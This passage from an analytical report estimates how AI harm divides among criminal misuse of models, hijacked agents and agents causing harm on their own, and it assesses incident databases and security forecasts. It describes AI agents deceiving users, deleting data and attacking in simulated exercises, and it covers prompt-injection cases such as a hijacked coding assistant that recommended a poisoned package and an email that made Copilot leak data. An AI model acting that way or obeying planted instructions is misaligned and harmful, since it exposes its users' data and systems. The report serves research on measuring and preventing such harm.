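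There are few documented cases of criminals using open-weight models, but that is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. Anthropic could study 832 banned accounts because it had the records, and nobody has equivalent records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. If misuse moves to open models, company reports could show exploitation falling even if it is actually rising.

Open-weight models could also increase hijacking. They were among the easiest targets in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, and if a business chooses one for its agent to save money, attackers can practise on the same model in private. So the open-weight argument favours exploitation most clearly where criminals use these models and businesses don't.

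Stolen passwords are another cheap alternative to hijacking. A thief with a working password can log in and take files without persuading a model to do anything, and can try the same password on other sites. Models also make passwords easier to find. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found over 600 passwords with a language model, about twice as many as with a conventional tool. Running the model cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but they calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

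Hijacking an agent has an advantage over stealing a password when the victim's accounts require a second login check. An agent that has already signed in has passed that check, and its actions may look normal to the bank or email provider. As more services adopt such checks, criminals may find it easier to trick the agent than to impersonate its owner.

The last premise of the rival argument is that agents make exploitation itself more profitable. Carlini and colleagues observe that criminals traditionally had to choose between cheap, identical attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few valuable targets, but models let them do both. Ransomware usually makes everyone the same threat, but a model can read a victim's messages and work out what that person would pay most to keep private. In the Enron emails, a model found evidence of an executive's affair without human help.

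Cheap labour also makes obscure software worth attacking. Suppose finding a flaw costs $20,000 and each user of the program is worth $1 to the thief. Attacking a program with 10,000 users would lose $10,000. If an agent finds the flaw for $2,000, the same attack makes $8,000. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in May 2025, models were still worse than expert humans at finding flaws. By 2026 one group had used agents to find more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month.

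The rival argument is stronger for the next few years, at least for the number of incidents. Cheaper automation helps both routes, but exploitation has far more potential victims and an established criminal trade. The case for hijacking is stronger where agents are already common and have valuable access, especially in software development. It is also stronger for severity than for the number of incidents, because one hijacked agent with the right credentials can expose thousands of people.

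### Harm without an attacker

Model-initiated harm needs a different formula, because nobody chooses it for profit:

expected harm = number of tasks × rate of harm per task × average severity

Attackers give up when they expect a loss, but an agent can go wrong on a task even if nobody gains from it. This kind of harm also doesn't depend on whether attackers would rather use stolen passwords. If people give agents more work and nothing else changes, the harm grows in proportion.

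The number of harmful incidents may rise even if the rate per task falls. Suppose each weekly user of OpenAI's two agents gives them 20 tasks a week, and one task in a million causes harm that nobody asked for (both numbers are invented). With July's 10 million users, there would have been 200 incidents a week. If the rate had halved by the end of September, when there were 35 million users, there would have been 350 a week.

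People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had given it a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. A longer task gives an agent more chances to do something harmful. If each step has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, a ten-step task has a chance of about one in 10,000 and a thousand-step task about one in 100. The average task could therefore become riskier even if agents became safer at each step.

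More capable models should make fewer simple mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder because they misread a request. But they may succeed at harmful shortcuts that a weaker model could not manage. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, practical obstacles were the main thing holding GPT-5.5 back, but newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how often agents do harm, and training seems to matter a lot. No good public figure yet exists for how often agents harm anyone in ordinary use, so nobody can say whether the overall rate is falling.

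The effect of capability on severity is easier to predict. People give a more capable agent longer jobs, more access and less supervision, because that makes it worth paying for, and it can do more with whatever it reaches. A few very bad incidents could also outweigh thousands of small ones. If 999 incidents cost $50 each and one costs $5 million, the single incident accounts for 99% of the loss. A developer could halve the number of small mistakes without noticeably reducing the total harm. Limiting what an agent can reach would probably reduce it more, because that caps the damage even when the model makes a bad decision.

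## Forecasts of the mix and the data to judge them

Nobody keeps a complete record of the harm AI does, and each partial record covers some routes to harm much better than others. This makes it hard to check any forecast of how harm will be divided among misuse of models' capabilities, hijacked agents and self-directed agents. Few forecasters have made one. They mostly predict that some kind of attack will become more common, which could happen whether its share of the total rises or falls.

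### What each source can see

| Source | What it records | Tends to overcount | Tends to undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' reports on banned accounts | Customers caught misusing the company's own models | Capability exploitation | Hijacking, model-initiated harm and anything done with open-weight models |
| Incident-response firms | Break-ins that victims pay someone to investigate | Hacking of large organisations, by any route | Scams on individuals, sexual imagery and agents' small mistakes |
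| Web scans | Instructions planted on public pages | Attempted hijacking | Successful hijacking, and both of the other routes entirely |
| Media-based databases | Incidents that somebody found newsworthy | Deepfakes and dramatic agent failures | Covert hijacking and minor model-initiated harm |

AI companies can find more misuse just by looking harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring against harm from agents, lists this as a bias in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, along with the inclusion of harm the companies prevented.

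Incident-response firms begin their investigations with the victim, so they can find hijackings that would never appear as a customer violating an AI provider's rules. Mandiant (2026) describes an attack on a software company in which the attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then stole the developer's GitHub tokens, spread a worm through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories and copied its source code. Another employee later installed a poisoned package published under the company's name.

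This is one of the most damaging hijackings on record, but Mandiant chose its case studies for their novelty, so the case doesn't show how common such attacks are. The firm's 2026 annual review found that software flaws were the most common way into victims' systems for the sixth year running. Its clients are also organisations that can afford an investigation, so its figures leave out individuals such as a pensioner cheated by a cloned voice or someone who loses a place in a fitness class.

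The two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, both draw mainly on news reports. A single entry can cover one faulty chatbot or many attacks. For example, the OECD entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, which has an AI-generated summary and labels, covers a Google report about attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026.

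Incident counts can also understate growth in harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The paper estimates that these represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because a few of the 2025 entries each described many people.

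Which company was involved also affects whether an incident gets recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases relying on media reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If an OpenAI agent and a small Portuguese firm's agent make the same mistake, the OpenAI agent's mistake is much more likely to end up in the database.

News coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, but that individual incidents get less attention as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. If so, the databases may exaggerate a shift towards agents, because another cloned-voice scam is less newsworthy than the first agent to do something strange.

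For evidence of model-initiated harm, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected users' posts on X about AI systems that appeared to deceive people or pursue aims of their own. People who post about such incidents tend to understand the technology and to have seen something dramatic. Professional developers often can't share what happened because their work is confidential. So the collection probably misses most incidents, especially the dull ones.

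Academic papers are a worse guide to the mix than any of these sources. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 cases from the AI Incident Database and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, while researchers often concentrated on adversarial attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts the large literature on AI and agent security with the relatively few documented incidents in actual use. Researchers have good reasons to study attacks before criminals use them, so the number of papers on prompt injection reflects researchers' interest and can't be used to estimate the number of victims.

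### What has happened since the 2024 count

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Marchal and colleagues' 2024 count using incidents from 2025 and 2026. Without one, there are no comparable shares for the whole mix.

The nearest thing is a catalogue of 199 agent incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Untrusted instructions, the root cause behind prompt injection, account for 82 of them, or 41%. That makes hijacking look like the main problem with agents, but most of these cases were demonstrations. The researchers separated the incidents by type of evidence:

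| Type of evidence | Incidents | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in actual use | 72 | 62 had no attacker, and 2 were prompt injections |
| Researchers' attacks on products | 89 | 76 were prompt injections |
| AI vendors' own evaluations | 28 | Nearly all had no attacker |
| Attack campaigns in threat reports | 10 | Attacks on agents |

Prompt injection's share falls from 41% to about 3% when only incidents that harmed someone in actual use are counted, and 86% of those incidents had no attacker. This fits the other evidence that hijacking is easy to demonstrate but still fairly rare in practice. The pattern is also partly due to detection, since a deleted database is much easier to notice than a stolen file.

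In the catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or from 21% of all incidents to 57%. Those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Some of the increase in incidents without an attacker must come from AI companies publishing more about their own tests, which supplied about 27 of the 90 such incidents. But even if all 27 were from 2026, the remaining 50 that year would be nearly four times the 2025 figure.

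*The Agent Incident Registry*, which has 487 records from 2022 to 2026, also separates demonstrated harm from actual harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. They called this a "real-world exploit" in their paper, but the registry lists it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. Without this rule, an increase in demonstrations by security researchers would look like an increase in criminal attacks.

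Neither collection can show the whole mix. At least 98 of the catalogue's 109 incidents with an attacker were attacks on agents, so few can be cases of criminals using their own agents, with those agents following instructions. Anthropic's reports show that there are many such criminals.

### Why a rising count can mislead

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often it does harm when they use it, and how often anyone reports the harm. In simplified form:

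recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share reported

Suppose use triples, harm per use halves and the share reported doubles. Recorded incidents triple, although each use has become safer.

Shares have the same problem when people report some kinds of harm more than others. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of capability exploitation and 100 hijackings in a year. If people report 10% of the exploitation and 1% of the hijackings, a database records 100 cases of exploitation and one hijacking, so hijacking appears to be 1% of the total. If companies then start reporting 10% of hijackings, the recorded share rises to 9%, even though criminals are doing nothing differently.

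Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare periods because a steady bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a total. They estimate use and harm separately, and give no answer if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That standard would probably rule out any current estimate of how often attackers hijack email assistants.

Laws that require companies to report incidents will provide limited data for judging these forecasts. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and it doesn't require the reports to be published either. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction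 required reports specifically about AI, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### Google's forecast for 2026

Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, published on 4 November 2025, is the most useful forecast to check because it is specific about both attackers' use of AI and attacks on AI. Greenberg (2025) told readers to expect "a significant rise in targeted attacks on enterprise AI systems" in *Preparing for Threats to Come*, a summary of the report.

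Google said it based its forecasts on current trends and data, and on the judgement of its security leaders and dozens of researchers and investigators, who see a lot of real attacks. But its forecasts about AI include no probabilities or numerical thresholds for success or failure, so scoring them takes some judgement.

| Google's expectation for 2026 | Evidence so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by attackers becomes the norm | Google's chief threat analyst now assumes that all attackers use AI | Probably right, though nobody has measured the share |
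| More attackers use agents to automate attacks | Anthropic and Google have both described attacks that agents largely ran | Right |
| Prompt injection rises significantly | 32% more malicious cases on web pages from November 2025 to February 2026, and injection tools for sale | Probably right about attempts |
| Attackers move from demonstrations to large-scale data theft and sabotage | A few serious campaigns, mostly against developers' tools | Partly right |
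| Employees' unapproved agents become a critical source of data leaks | No reliable count | Impossible to score |

The fourth expectation matters most for the mix, and the evidence is ambiguous. According to Mandiant, TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, used more than half a dozen methods against AI tools and open-source software, including prompt injections that manipulated coding assistants and security scanners. This large campaign therefore included hijacking, but the group used ordinary malware for much of the theft. Google was right about the targets but only partly right about the method.

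Google Cloud also hedged. Its forecast describes prompt injection as "a present danger" that would increase throughout 2026. Just above that, it says only that people may increasingly discuss prompt injection in security research, which would have come true even if there were no victims.

Google also predicted that ransomware, data theft and extortion would remain the most financially disruptive kind of cybercrime in 2026. So although Google warned strongly about prompt injection, it did not expect it to cause more financial disruption than those crimes.

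### Other forecasts

On capability exploitation, Anthropic researchers predicted in the same month that the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks would keep falling (quoted in MSSP Alert's *Google*, 2025). The prediction has held up well. Much of the evidence for it, such as the cases of the lone activist and the two undergraduates, comes from Anthropic itself, but Google's cases also support it.

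In April 2026, after its scan of the web, Google said it expected the scale and sophistication of attempted injections to grow "in the near future". Besides the 32% rise, it argued that more capable agents are more valuable targets and that attackers' own agents make attempts cheaper. Both reasons are sound. Security companies found criminal tools and crypto payment scams that summer, which suggests that sophistication has grown. But the forecast has no end date, and testing the part about scale would require another scan that reports the number of cases as well as the percentage change.

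The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is more cautious. It says that criminals and state-backed attackers are actively using AI, that AI-driven manipulation may increase as models improve, and that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. It also says there is little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake sexual images are. These statements are mostly about the present, so they can't be scored as forecasts of the mix, but the shortage of data is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of it.

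Security vendors are usually less cautious. Palo Alto Networks' *6 Predictions for the AI Economy* warned that in 2026 an insider threat "can take the form of a rogue AI agent" whose goals an attacker could hijack. Because the forecast says only that this "can" happen, it is almost impossible to prove wrong. The company later reviewed its own forecast in *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), where Haider Pasha, its security chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wrote that the warning about agents had "more than played out". He did not say how many agents had been hijacked. The review's main figure is the ratio of machine identities, such as software accounts, to human ones, which had risen from 82:1 to 109:1. The increase gives attackers more potential targets, but it is not evidence that any were attacked.

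Other predictions described kinds of attack that had already happened. In *Security Experts Dire Warning on AI Agents in 2026*, Mallett (2026) reported in January that researchers expected hackers to target AI agents that year. Hackers did, but the Nx attackers had already used developers' coding agents to look for secrets in August 2025.

Predictions from vendors and consultancies deserve less weight than incident data, even when the forecasters are honest. These firms sell protection or advice, so alarming forecasts bring them customers. They rarely lose anything by being wrong, and vague wording lets them claim success afterwards. Google also sells security, so its forecasts deserve some of the same skepticism, but it has published evidence against the more alarming view, including a finding that most injections on the web were crude or harmless.

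### What forecasters expect in 2027

Forecasts for 2027 emphasise attackers' own agents. According to the Thai news site posttoday (2026), Steve Ledzian, a technology chief for Google Cloud's security business and Mandiant in Japan and Asia-Pacific, expects two main developments: fully autonomous attack software that needs only the name of a target, and attack tools that are better at hiding. Both would be capability exploitation.

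The security company Kaspersky expects attacks "involving" AI agents to become more common, according to *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026). These could be attacks by agents, attacks that hijack agents, or both, so the prediction could come true even if hijacking stayed rare. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) collects experts' predictions, including rogue agents and gaps in cyber insurance.

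None of these forecasts, for either year, predicts that hijacking or model-initiated harm will make up a larger share of the total. Google's claim that AI use would become the norm is about the share of attackers who use AI. If every hacker starts using an agent, capability exploitation grows. These forecasts therefore don't support the claim that the mix will shift.

### Three questions for 2028

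A forecast of the mix needs a number, a deadline and an agreed way to count. Forecasters could settle these three questions by the end of 2028:

1. Among all AI incidents that harm someone, does hijacking account for at least 10%?
2. Among the most severe of those incidents, do hijacking and model-initiated harm together account for at least half?
3. Among harmful incidents in which an agent acted, does capability exploitation account for less than half?

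The thresholds are arbitrary, but each would mark a clear change or settle a disagreement. All three questions could cover incidents from July 2027 to June 2028, leaving six months for reports to come out and for researchers to classify the incidents. Demonstrations would not count. Two people would independently classify each incident by route, as in the 2024 study. A campaign against many victims would count as one incident, with the number of victims also recorded.

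To answer the first question, researchers would need to repeat the 2024 search and extend it to incidents with no malicious person behind them. If they found 200 incidents and 10% were hijackings, the margin of error from chance alone would be about four percentage points either way. With 500 incidents at the same share, it would be under three.

A bigger search would still miss hijackings that organisations keep secret, so researchers would need to confidentially ask a random sample of organisations what had happened to their agents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using the audit records of organisations that run AI systems, along with logs of near misses (failures caught in time). Aviation has a mature system for confidential reports of this kind. If even 2% of firms in a good sample had suffered a harmful hijacking in the past year, the public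 databases would be missing almost all such hijackings.

The second question needs a definition of "severe", such as a loss of at least $10 million or the exposure of at least a million people's private data. Incidents this large are harder to hide, and many would appear in breach notices, court records, company accounts and insurance claims. There would also be few of them. If there were 20 in the year, each would account for five percentage points of the result, so a few incidents could decide the answer. Researchers should publish the list of incidents as well as the percentage.

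The new reporting laws could help show the mix among severe incidents, provided that regulators publish at least the number of each kind. They could also skew the apparent mix, because a leading developer in California would have to report a dangerous loss of control over its own agent, but nobody has to file an AI report about a $20 million fraud carried out with an open-weight model.

The answer to the third question depends most on which incidents researchers include. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 72 incidents of harm in actual use, 86% of them without an attacker. Adding 200 criminal campaigns in which agents obeyed their users would reduce that share to 23%, and prompt injection's share from about 3% to under 1%. Answering the question therefore requires combining the existing catalogues with evidence from incident-response firms and AI companies about criminals' own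 agents.

Answering it also requires knowing why the agent acted. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the cause might be a malicious email, a bad instruction or the agent's own choice, and news stories often don't include that detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information. It contrasts them with a draft EU code of practice that committed AI companies to giving authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and a root cause analysis, including the relevant outputs. Researchers would need similar records for ordinary incidents, showing what the user asked for, what the agent read and what it did next. Many organisations may not keep those records for long, so anyone who wants an answer in 2028 should ask them to start saving them by mid-2027.
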